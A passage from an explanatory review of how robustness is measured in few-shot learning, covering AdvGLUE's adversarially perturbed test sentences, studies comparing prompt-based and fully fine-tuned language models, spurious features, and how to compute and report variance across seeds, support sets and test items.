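LP-FT's ordinary accuracy on Camelyon also fell as the small training sets grew, from 87.6% with 3,000 images to 81.3% with 15,000 and 76.1% with 30,000. Ten times as many labels should not lower accuracy by 11 points, so unsuitable settings are a more likely explanation than the added data. They could also account for some of the missing robustness.

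The two runs probably understate the uncertainty. Singh and colleagues used ImageNet subsets from earlier work on MSN and created and published one fixed subset for each of the other settings. They do not report drawing new training images for the second run, so the standard deviation of 6.59 points seems to leave out the effect of choosing different images. Two runs are also too few to estimate any spread well. The appendix gives no repeated runs for ImageNet or for interventions with MSN.

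### A test built to fool language models

In language, the usual adversarial test is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, based on five tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. They made most of its examples as follows:

1. Take sentences from GLUE and alter them automatically, for example by adding typos, replacing words with near-synonyms or changing the sentence structure.
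2. Search for changes that fool at least one of three models already fine-tuned on the full GLUE training data: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models.
3. Keep only the altered sentences that fool all three models.
4. Discard sentences with more than 15% of their words changed, if the attack worked word by word.
5. Show the rest to five people, and keep those where at least four agree on a label and it matches the original.

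Wang and colleagues found that the filters removed around 90% of the automatically generated examples, many of which had changed meaning or confused the human judges. One film review that passed the filters has "bybble" in place of "bubble". Wang and colleagues also added distracting phrases, web addresses and examples written by people.

Every automatically generated example in AdvGLUE had already fooled a BERT model, which makes the benchmark much harder than a test with random typos. BERT scored below random guessing on it, which is possible because of this selection.

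The drop in scores from GLUE to AdvGLUE combines the effect of the alterations with the effect of testing on different items. The altered sentences come from the small fraction of GLUE items on which the attacks succeeded, and those items may have been harder to begin with. Some of the human-written examples have no clean version in GLUE.

### Does prompting make few-shot learners easier to fool?

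*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses AdvGLUE to compare few-shot learners with a model trained on all the labels. It reports six tasks, counting two versions of MNLI, an inference test, separately. Each few-shot learner started from the language model ALBERT and received 64 examples per class.

Classic fine-tuning adds a new classification layer. LM-BFF uses a fill-in-the-blank prompt with demonstrations. PET combines models trained with four different prompts, and iPET also uses an earlier version of the model to label unlabelled sentences, then trains on them. The table includes the relative drops that Nookala and colleagues report and adds two other measures. Random guessing would average 44.4% over the six tasks.

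| Learner | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop in points | Relative drop | Drop after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 32.4 | 35.3% | 69% |
| Classic fine-tuning, few-shot | 66.2% | 50.9% | 15.3 | 23.1% | 70% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.1 | 36.9% | 81% |
| PET, several prompts | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 | 27.2% | 63% |
| iPET, unlabelled data | 80.8% | 58.1% | 22.7 | 28.1% | 62% |

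Nookala and colleagues conclude that plain prompt-based tuning (LM-BFF) is less robust than full fine-tuning, and that using unlabelled data or several prompts reverses this. The first conclusion depends on the measure, because LM-BFF has the larger relative drop but the smaller drop in points. Subtracting chance performance from the scores favours full fine-tuning more strongly, but this calculation is only approximate because models can do worse than guessing on this test.

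Measured by relative drop in accuracy, LM-BFF did worse than full fine-tuning on three of the six tasks and better on the other three, although according to the text it did worse on four. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the result depends on the score used. LM-BFF has a larger drop than full fine-tuning in accuracy but a much smaller one in F1, a score that accounts for both missed matches and false ones.

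The difference of 1.6 percentage points between the relative drops could easily be due to chance. AdvGLUE has a public development set of 738 items and a hidden test set of 4,978, and Nookala and colleagues do not make clear which they used for the few-shot learners. The smallest task, RTE, has 81 items in the public set and 304 in the hidden one. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items is

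$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

LM-BFF scored 58.8% on AdvGLUE's altered RTE sentences. The standard error of that score is 5.5 points if it was measured on the 81 items in the public set, or 2.8 points if it was measured on the 304 in the hidden set. LM-BFF's average score over all six AdvGLUE tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points on the public set or 0.8 on the hidden set.

The full fine-tuning scores match the ALBERT results that Wang and colleagues published for the hidden test set, so Nookala and colleagues apparently copied them. If they also tested the few-shot learners on the hidden set, the 1.6-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If they used the public set, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the two rows come from different test items. Both estimates treat the rows as independent and leave out variation between training runs, which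 is unknown for full fine-tuning because its row has no standard deviations.

The advantage of PET and iPET over LM-BFF is better supported. Their relative drops are nine to ten percentage points smaller, a difference much larger than the sampling error on either set.

It is less clear that unlabelled data and multiple prompts caused PET's advantage. LM-BFF trained for 1,000 steps and PET for 250. On a two-class task with 128 examples and a batch size of eight, that is about 62 passes through the data for LM-BFF and 16 for PET. Andreassen and colleagues found that long fine-tuning can remove robustness, so the shorter training may have helped PET. PET also used different prompts and no demonstrations.

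iPET trained on two random samples of 64 examples per class, so it may have had up to 128 different examples. The extra labels probably explain only part of its lead. On altered film reviews, LM-BFF scored 54.1% with 64 examples per class and 58.8% with 128, while iPET scored 65.9%.

Nookala and colleagues also repeated the methods differently. They drew five random training sets for LM-BFF, but describe four prompts for PET and two samples of data for iPET. However, their results table gives averages over five runs for every learner. LM-BFF's standard deviation includes the effect of drawing new examples, but PET's and iPET's may not.

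Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of examples for LM-BFF on film reviews (SST-2) and on one version of MNLI:

| Examples per class | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, SST-2 | 39% | 41% | 42% | 38% | 33% |
| Relative drop, MNLI | 29% | 34% | 39% | 36% | 36% |

They conclude that more examples make LM-BFF more robust, but on both tasks the drop grew as the number of examples increased to 64, and on MNLI it never returned to its starting level. The main comparison used 64 examples, where the drop was largest on both tasks. Full fine-tuning lost about 30% on SST-2 and 42% on MNLI. LM-BFF's relative drop was smaller than full fine-tuning's on MNLI with every number of examples, and larger on SST-2.

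### Why the language studies disagree

Nookala and colleagues contrast their results with two studies of natural shifts, in which prompting seemed to make few-shot learners more robust. The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because the studies compared different kinds of learners. Liu and colleagues compared prompt-based fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning when both had the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Nookala and colleagues compared a few-shot learner with a model trained on all the labels, which was ten points more accurate on GLUE.

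Liu and colleagues are also cautious about their result. They tested two other ways to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, using larger models and using more pretraining data, and neither reliably made models more robust. Larger models improved average robustness on sentiment but not on inference or question answering. More pretraining data helped with inference and sentiment but not with question answering. On one pair of sentiment datasets, larger models were less robust because they had trained on single sentences and the shifted reviews were whole paragraphs.

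Awadalla and colleagues compared few-shot learners with fully fine-tuned models. At the same accuracy on ordinary questions, few-shot learners that generated an answer from a prompt did better on shifted questions than fully fine-tuned models. Those that used a new layer to mark the answer in the passage did about as well as fully fine-tuned models, so a small number of examples was not enough to make a model robust. The fully fine-tuned models were less robust only relative to their ordinary accuracy. The best of them scored more than ten points higher than the best in-context learner on ordinary questions and about the same on shifted ones.

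Differences in test data could explain some of the disagreement. Awadalla and colleagues used questions about news, films, medicine and other subjects, which nobody had altered to fool a model. A prompt might help a learner with new subjects without helping it cope with a misspelt key word.

But prompting is not always less robust on adversarial data. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compared prompt-based tuning of RoBERTa-base with tuning a new classification layer, using between 0.05% and 10% of the training data. Prompt-based tuning was more robust to adversarial changes on a set of news articles when training data was scarce, and on BoolQ when both learners had the same clean accuracy. These results point in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' average result, even though the test was adversarial.

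The choice of measure probably explains more. In Nookala and colleagues' results, classic fine-tuning had a much smaller relative drop in accuracy than LM-BFF, but the two were almost equally accurate on AdvGLUE, at 50.9% and 51.3%. Classic fine-tuning looks robust mainly because it was 15 points less accurate on clean sentences. Comparing the two at equal clean accuracy would avoid this problem, but it would require training classic fine-tuning on more examples until it matched LM-BFF's 81%, which Nookala and colleagues did not do.

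Random variation is enough to explain the small difference between LM-BFF and full fine-tuning, and it affects the other studies too. Liu and colleagues searched over random seeds along with other settings and kept the model with the best ordinary accuracy, so their curves reflect lucky runs more than typical ones. They suspect that unstable training on fewer than 1,000 examples made one of their larger models look less robust.

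The available evidence suggests that prompt-based tuning is often more robust than adding a new classification layer when labels are scarce and clean accuracy is equal, but it does not establish whether few-shot learners are more or less robust than fully trained ones. To separate the three explanations, a researcher would need to test the same learners on natural and adversarial data, match their clean accuracy, and repeat the comparison with new training examples.

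The models in these language studies date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Some newer methods aim to make few-shot learners resist attacks. For example, AdvCLIP-LoRA (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP on adversarial examples while adjusting only a small number of added parameters. It is designed for attacks that alter an image too slightly for people to notice, which is a different problem from the shifts that Singh and colleagues tested.

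### Features that match the label by accident

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of the word "cat" in the inference dataset SNLI, where it tends to appear in sentence pairs labelled as contradictions. A few-shot learner that never sees "cat" in training cannot learn to associate it with contradiction.

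Researchers can test for a false rule by building data in which it fails. In MNLI and SNLI, most sentence pairs that share many words are labeled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The HANS test set also contains pairs that share many words, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them, so a model that relies entirely on shared words scores 50%.

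Small support sets may protect a learner from false rules that hold across a whole dataset, but they can also create new ones by chance. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as grass in the background, appears in half of all images regardless of class. In a two-class task with *n* images per class, the probability that it appears in every image of one class and none of the other is

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2n}$$

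In a two-class task, a binary feature that is unrelated to class and appears in half of all images has a 50% chance of separating the classes perfectly with 1 shot and about a 0.2% chance with 5 shots. If images have 100 such features and they are independent, about 50 of them will separate the classes perfectly in a typical 1-shot task. In a 5-shot task, there is still an 18% chance that at least one will. With hundreds of images per class, this would almost never happen.

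An ordinary benchmark can hide this weakness because its query images are a random mixture, so the accidental rule lowers accuracy only partly. FewSTAB, a 2024 benchmark for few-shot image classifiers, builds tasks where relying on such a feature leads to wrong answers. For instance, the support set could show dogs on grass and cats on sofas, while the query set shows dogs on sofas and cats on grass. A learner that classifies by background would get every query wrong. FewSTAB uses a pretrained vision-language model to identify features in existing test images, so researchers do not have to label the backgrounds by hand.

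Suppose a learner scores 85% on randomly drawn queries and 60% on queries with the backgrounds reversed. The 25-point gap measures reliance on the background only if both tests use the same support set. If the first test drew its own random support images, the gap would also include the effect of learning from different examples.

The reversed task is also harder than most real ones. When every dog in the support set is on grass, the images alone cannot show whether the label refers to the animal or the background. A learner can answer correctly only if pretraining has made it more likely to link the label to the animal than to the grass, so the score depends on pretraining as well as on how the learner uses its few examples.

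## Reporting variance and testing differences

In the original sentiment example, the same learner had a robustness drop of 12 points in one run and 7 in another. The support set, training seed and typos all changed between the runs, so we cannot tell which change mattered. We also cannot tell from these runs whether a rival learner with a drop of 9 points is more or less robust.

### What an interval describes

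In an earlier invented example, five noisy copies of the same 200 reviews gave an average drop of 11.2 points. The *standard deviation*, 1.9 points, describes how far a single drop typically lies from that average. The *standard error* describes how far the average itself would typically move if someone repeated the exercise with five new copies. For *n* independent repetitions, it is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, or about 0.9 points here. A 95% *confidence interval* extends a few standard errors either side of the average:

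$$\bar\Delta \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation. The multiplier *t* is close to 2 with many repetitions but 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three, because so few results give only a rough estimate of *s*. The interval for the five drops is 11.2 ± 2.4 points.

Papers often print "±" without specifying which quantity follows it. This matters because, with 600 tasks, the standard error is about 1/24 of the standard deviation.

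An interval also reflects only the variation from what changed between repetitions. The ± 2.4 comes from testing one adapted learner on the same 200 reviews with new typos each time, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with new support sets, seeds or reviews.

### Splitting the variance of a drop

The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent sources add up. Suppose a researcher draws $n_S$ support sets, trains with $n_r$ seeds on each, and tests every adapted learner on the same $n_T$ reviews and the same $n_\nu$ noisy copies. If each review gets its own random typos, the variance of the average drop is roughly

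$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\Delta) \approx \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_S\,n_r} + \frac{\sigma_\nu^2}{n_\nu\,n_T} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T}$$

The four terms come from support sets, seeds, typos and the choice of reviews. The formula leaves out interactions, such as typos that do more harm with one support set than with another.

For the last two terms, the researcher can use the answers from a single run. In the original example, typos changed 30 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If *b* and *c* are those two counts and *n* is the number of reviews, the standard error of the drop is

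$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

which gives 2.9 points. If 24 answers had changed, all from right to wrong, the drop would still be 12 points but the standard error would be 2.3. The two accuracies are therefore not enough to calculate it. A researcher who ignores the pairing and treats the clean and noisy scores as separate samples would get 3.6.

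The 2.9 points (a variance of 8.3) includes variation from both new reviews and new typos. With the reviews held fixed, the variance across the five noisy copies was 3.7, which leaves 4.6 for the choice of reviews. Suppose also that the drop has a standard deviation of 3.6 points between support sets and 2 points between seeds (these figures are also invented). The table shows how each design divides the variance, in squared points.

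| Design | Support sets | Seeds | Typos | Reviews | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 support set, 1 noisy copy, 200 reviews | 12.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 points |
| 10 support sets, 1 noisy copy, 200 reviews | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 support sets, 1 noisy copy, 200 reviews | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 support sets, 5 noisy copies, 200 reviews | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
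| 10 support sets, 1 noisy copy, 1,000 reviews | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Going from 10 support sets to 100 takes ten times as much training but hardly reduces the error, while adding 800 test reviews nearly halves it. The best design would be different with other figures, which is a reason to measure each source of error separately.

In the second design, a standard error calculated from the ten drops will be about 1.3 points instead of 3.2. All ten runs used the same reviews and typos, so a set of reviews that happens to be fragile raises every drop by a similar amount, which does not show up in the spread.

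### New tasks from old images

*Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem on a larger scale in few-shot image benchmarks. These benchmarks usually draw 600 tasks at random from one dataset, so the same image can appear in many tasks. DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has 840 test images. A task with five classes, each with five support images and 15 query images, uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average.

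Lafargue and colleagues call the resulting interval *closed*, which means it describes results on new tasks built from the same images. Readers usually want an *open* interval, which describes results on new images from the same source. To calculate an open interval, they use each image at most once, which leaves only about eight tasks for DTD. The table compares the two intervals for CLIP with a logistic regression classifier.

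| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy, closed interval | Accuracy, open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.6% ± 0.5 | 91.0% ± 0.9 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 0.9 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7.7 million | 75.8% ± 0.7 | 75.5% ± 0.4 |

The open intervals are 3.8 times as wide on average, although the paper's text inverts this ratio. Quickdraw is an exception because it has enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks. On DTD, quadrupling the number of overlapping tasks would halve the closed interval without adding any new texture images.

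A smaller query set leaves more images for other tasks. With five query images per class instead of 15, DTD would supply about 16 separate tasks. In their experiments, open intervals were narrowest with roughly one query image per class for 1-shot tasks, five for 5-shot tasks and seven for 10-shot tasks.

On Traffic Signs, both sampling methods use the same images, yet their averages are six points apart and both intervals are narrow. One possible reason is that some classes are much larger than others. When each image can appear only once, the small classes run out of images and the later tasks contain mostly large classes. The open interval may then describe a different mix of tasks as well as new images.

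In the paper's most striking result, fine-tuned DINO was significantly more accurate than CLIP with class averages when tasks from Traffic Signs overlapped, but significantly less accurate in a paired test on separate tasks. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that the dataset favours one method over the other. But both tests used the same dataset, so a different mix of classes seems a more likely explanation.

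### Comparing two learners

Suppose a learner's clean and noisy accuracies each have a standard deviation of 8 points across support sets, with a correlation of 0.9. (These figures are invented.) Using the formula for the variance of *C* − *N*, the drop has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2 - 2(0.9)(8)(8)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

If the researcher used different support sets for the clean and noisy tests, it would be 11.3 points.

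Now the researcher wants to know whether learner A has a smaller drop than learner B, and both drops vary by 3.6 points. If each learner gets its own *n* support sets, the 95% margin on the difference between their average drops is

$$t_{2n-2}\times 3.6\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If both learners get the same support sets and their drops have a correlation of $\rho$, the margin becomes

$$t_{n-1}\times 3.6\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

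The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.6.

| Support sets per learner | Margin, separate draws | Margin, shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.1 points | ±7.9 points |
| 10 | ±3.4 | ±2.3 |
| 30 | ±1.8 | ±1.2 |

With three draws, the researcher can rule out chance only if one learner's drop is about eight points smaller than the other's. Sharing the draws between learners hardly helps with so few draws. It lowers the standard error, but leaves only three differences to estimate it from, so the t multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30. With 30 draws, sharing cuts the required difference by about a third. Matching that with separate draws would take about 70 support sets for each learner.

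These margins account only for variation from drawing new support sets. Testing both learners on the same reviews and typos also removes some of the variation those sources add to the difference between the learners, because a fragile set of reviews increases both drops.

Lafargue and colleagues measured how much pairing helps when comparing methods by ordinary accuracy. On Traffic Signs, the accuracies of two methods on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.675. If both methods vary equally, pairing makes the confidence interval for their difference 43% narrower than it would be without pairing. Across all nine datasets, they made 135 comparisons between methods on separate tasks. Comparing the methods' individual confidence intervals gave a conclusive result in 57 comparisons, and paired tests did so in 94.

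Part of that improvement probably does not come from pairing. Lafargue and colleagues counted the first kind of comparison as conclusive only when the two intervals did not overlap, which is too strict even for independent samples. If each interval is ±1 point, the averages must be more than two points apart to avoid overlap, but a direct test of the difference requires a gap of only about 1.4 points.

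### Overlapping intervals in FewTrans

Luo and colleagues applied the overlap rule to nine ways of adapting CLIP's image network. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 81.0% over the ten FewTrans datasets. The best method, TSA, which adds small trainable modules to the network, averaged 82.3%. Both scores have a reported margin of ±1.0. Because the intervals overlap, they conclude that all the methods perform similarly, except training only a classifier on top of the network, which did worse.

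Every method faced the same tasks in the same order, so overlap is the wrong test. The margin is also too wide for an average over ten datasets. The printed ±1.0 matches the average of the ten separate margins, but errors on different datasets partly cancel. If $m_j$ is the margin on dataset *j*, the margin on the average of ten is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} m_j^2}$$

or about ±0.3 for either method. With that correction, the intervals run from 80.7% to 81.3% and from 82.0% to 82.6%, and they no longer overlap.

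TSA's lead of 1.3 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were drawn from these ten datasets. We can be less sure that it would hold on other datasets. TSA led by 5.6 points on images of fungi, trailed slightly on two datasets and was within 2.5 points on the rest. If the ten datasets were a random sample of those a user might have, the 95% interval for the average lead would run from about 0.1 to 2.6 points. TSA is also the best of eight alternatives to fine-tuning, so its lead is probably a little inflated.

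Luo and colleagues ran paired tests for one pair of methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. They report 600 tasks on each of ten datasets, or 6,000 in total. LoRA was ahead by 0.85 points, with a *p-value* (the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally accurate) of 9 × 10⁻⁷. They found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets.

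They also report *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. It was 0.22 in LoRA's favour, which by convention is a small effect. If the differences are normally distributed, LoRA would do better on about 59% of tasks.

However, the published figures do not fit 6,000 tasks. In a paired test with effect size *d* and *n* tasks, the test statistic is $t = d\sqrt n$. On Aircraft, *d* was 0.10, which would give a p-value of about 0.015 with 600 tasks. Luo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.49, which fits 50 tasks. The other datasets show the same pattern. The fine-tuning score on Aircraft, 63.39%, is also identical to the ensemble's score in their earlier experiment with 50 one-shot tasks. With the same effect sizes and 600 tasks per dataset, nine of the ten differences would be significant instead of four. The lack of a significant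 difference on most datasets may therefore be due more to the number of tasks than to the methods.

Assuming 500 tasks in total, the 95% interval for LoRA's lead is about 0.5 to 1.2 points, so the lead is probably real but small, at one more correct answer in every 118 images. A lead that small would rarely justify a slower method, but LoRA was faster, taking 5.5 hours for 600 tasks on one GPU compared with 13.3 hours for full fine-tuning.

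### How much scores vary between seeds and splits

Kolev, Trouton and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, trained few-shot learners to recognise atomic defects in microscope images of surfaces. They measured two sources of variation with unusually many repetitions, training each learner first with 50 seeds and then with 50 different splits of the data into training and validation parts. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of silicon defect, with three labelled examples of each.

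| Learner | Main published result | Average over 50 seeds (SD) | Average over 50 splits (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 98.9% ± 0.3 | 98.0% (0.6) | 97.6% (1.0) |
| SimpleShot | 94.7% ± 0.7 | 93.5% (2.4) | 94.0% (1.9) |
| Matching network | 94.5% ± 0.9 | 70.5% (7.3) | 79.2% (6.8) |
| Relation network | 58.6% ± 1.7 | 57.5% (9.1) | 54.4% (11.1) |

SimpleShot trains as an ordinary classifier and then compares images with class averages, while the relation network learns its own measure of distance. Kolev and colleagues suggest that the relation network varied most because it has more parameters to learn from little data.

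The prototypical network is better than the rest on all of these measures, and its results barely depend on the seed. The matching network's main result is misleading because it appears to tie with SimpleShot, while the network's average over 50 seeds is 23 points lower. The ±0.9 covers only how one trained network's results vary with the choice of support and query images at test time.

Kolev and colleagues describe their main results as the best outcome for each learner and surface. Even so, a lucky seed alone does not easily explain the 94.5% score. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 70.5% and a standard deviation of 7.3, the best of 50 seeds should score about 87%. The distribution may be skewed, or something else may have differed between the experiments.

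The figures for splits are not quite comparable between learners. A new split moved individual images between training and validation for SimpleShot, but it moved whole classes for the other three, which is a larger change.

Seeds can matter as much for recent large models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested *soft prompting* on object detection, where a model must find and label each object in an image. The method adds one to three learned vectors to the input of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers trained with three seeds on each of eight datasets, with only ten labelled images available per dataset. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. On images of lacrosse games, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 on a scale from 0 to 100.

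To find the source of the variation, the researchers tested the same trained prompts three times with different seeds for generating answers. The standard deviation was never more than about half a point, so nearly all the variation came from training. LoRA's scores varied less on six of the eight datasets, but they weren't always higher. On one dataset, they varied by only 0.15 points around an average of 5.0, while soft prompting's scores varied by 5.6 points around an average of 13.5.

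The paper's main claim, that soft prompting matches LoRA, is based on single runs, in which each scored 14.2 points over 20 datasets. In the experiment with three seeds, soft prompting averaged 14.0 over the eight datasets with the original seed, but 9.8 and 10.2 with the other two. Averaged over all three seeds, soft prompting scored 11.3 and LoRA 12.3.

One dataset accounts for nearly all of that gap, and its results are inconsistent. The prompt from the original seed scored 28.8 on it in the comparison of training seeds, but between 12 and 13 in the repeated tests. Without this dataset, soft prompting and LoRA score 10.0 and 10.1, which still supports the claim that they are about equal. The original seed still looks lucky, scoring 11.9 points compared with 9.2 and 8.9 for the other seeds.

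Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the variation itself. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be between half and six times the measured one. With Kolev and colleagues' 50 seeds, it is probably between 16% below and 25% above the measured one.

### When robustness varies more than accuracy

Networks with almost identical accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image networks that differed only in their seed on MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits. This was ordinary training, not few-shot learning. They measured *certified robustness*, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer.

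The standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for accuracy and up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. For frost detection on images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 and up to 11.8 points.

The contrast is partly a result of the design. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which left the accuracies little room to differ. Certified robustness also varied most where its average was falling fastest, from 82% to 22% as the permitted change to each pixel grew from 0.006 to 0.008. In that range, small differences in how much change each network can withstand become large differences in the share of images certified as robust.

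In few-shot tests with injected noise, if accuracy falls sharply between noise rates of 20% and 40%, a drop measured at 30% could vary much more between runs than one measured at 10%. Measuring the drop at several noise rates would show whether this happens.

Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers that propose ways to increase certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Improvements of that size could be due to chance if the methods vary as much as Le and Cao's small networks, but the published results don't show whether they do.

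None of these experiments varied support sets, seeds and noise draws together, so they cannot show how these sources of variation interact. Pecher and colleagues found 415 papers on random variation in learning from few labels, of which 254 acknowledge the problem without investigating it further. Their survey leaves out adversarial robustness.

A combined experiment with five support sets, three seeds for each and three noisy copies of the test set takes only 15 training runs and yields 45 performance drops. These are enough to check whether the same typos do more harm with some support sets than with others.

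### Resampling test items and choosing the best run

Researchers can estimate the effect of the test items without collecting more by using the *bootstrap*. It treats the available data as a stand-in for the population and draws from it repeatedly:

1. For every support set, record whether the adapted learner labelled each review correctly in its clean and noisy versions.
2. Draw support sets at random from those in the experiment, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
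3. Draw 200 reviews in the same way, and keep each review's clean and noisy results together.
4. Calculate the average drop for this combination.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the drops is an approximate confidence interval.

To compare two learners, the researcher uses the same resampled support sets and reviews for both and records the difference between their drops. Resampling only the reviews gives an interval for the existing adapted learners on new reviews, while resampling only the support sets gives one for new support sets on the existing reviews. The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few support sets. With only three, it underestimates the standard error from variation between support sets by about 18%.

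Le and Cao used a simpler kind of resampling to test whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others. They split their 100 test images into two halves and correlated the networks' certified robustness on one half with that on the other. The correlation was above 0.96 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

The low correlation of 0.31 does not prove that robustness fails to carry over to new images, because with only ten networks its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The ten Mars networks also usually differed by only about six points, which is hard to detect with 50 images.

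Choosing the best of several runs makes this variation look like an improvement. If a learner's drop varies by 3.6 points between runs, as in the invented example, the smallest of five drops will be about 4.2 points below the average, and the smallest of ten about 5.5 points below. A researcher who compares the best of ten runs of a new method with a typical run of an old one could therefore report a large gain even when the methods are equally robust.

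Someone deploying a single model may reasonably pick the most robust seed, provided they choose it on development data and test it on other items. The test result describes only that model, so a claim about the method requires the average over all runs, including the bad ones.

### What to report

The table lists the minimum a reader needs to interpret a few-shot robustness drop or to compare two of them.

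| Item | Minimum to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and settings | All labels used for training and selection, and whether the development data were clean or noisy | Extra labels or noisy development data change the learner being tested |
| Support sets | How many, how the researcher drew them, and whether all learners got the same ones | Three draws can leave a margin of eight points |
| Seeds | How many, and whether each support set had its own | A spread over seeds on one support set says nothing about other support sets |
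| Noise | The rule, the share of words or pixels it changed, and the number of noisy copies | Equal nominal rates can do unequal damage |
| Test items | How many, with counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right | The standard error of a drop depends on both counts |
| Scores | Clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and chance level | Readers can calculate any measure of robustness from these |
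| Uncertainty | Whether "±" is a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval, and what varied between repetitions | An interval for new tasks can be far too narrow for new data |
| Comparisons | The difference between learners on the same draws, with its own interval | Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference |
| Selection | The number of runs and variants tried, and whether the result is an average or the best | The best of ten runs can look several points more robust than the average |
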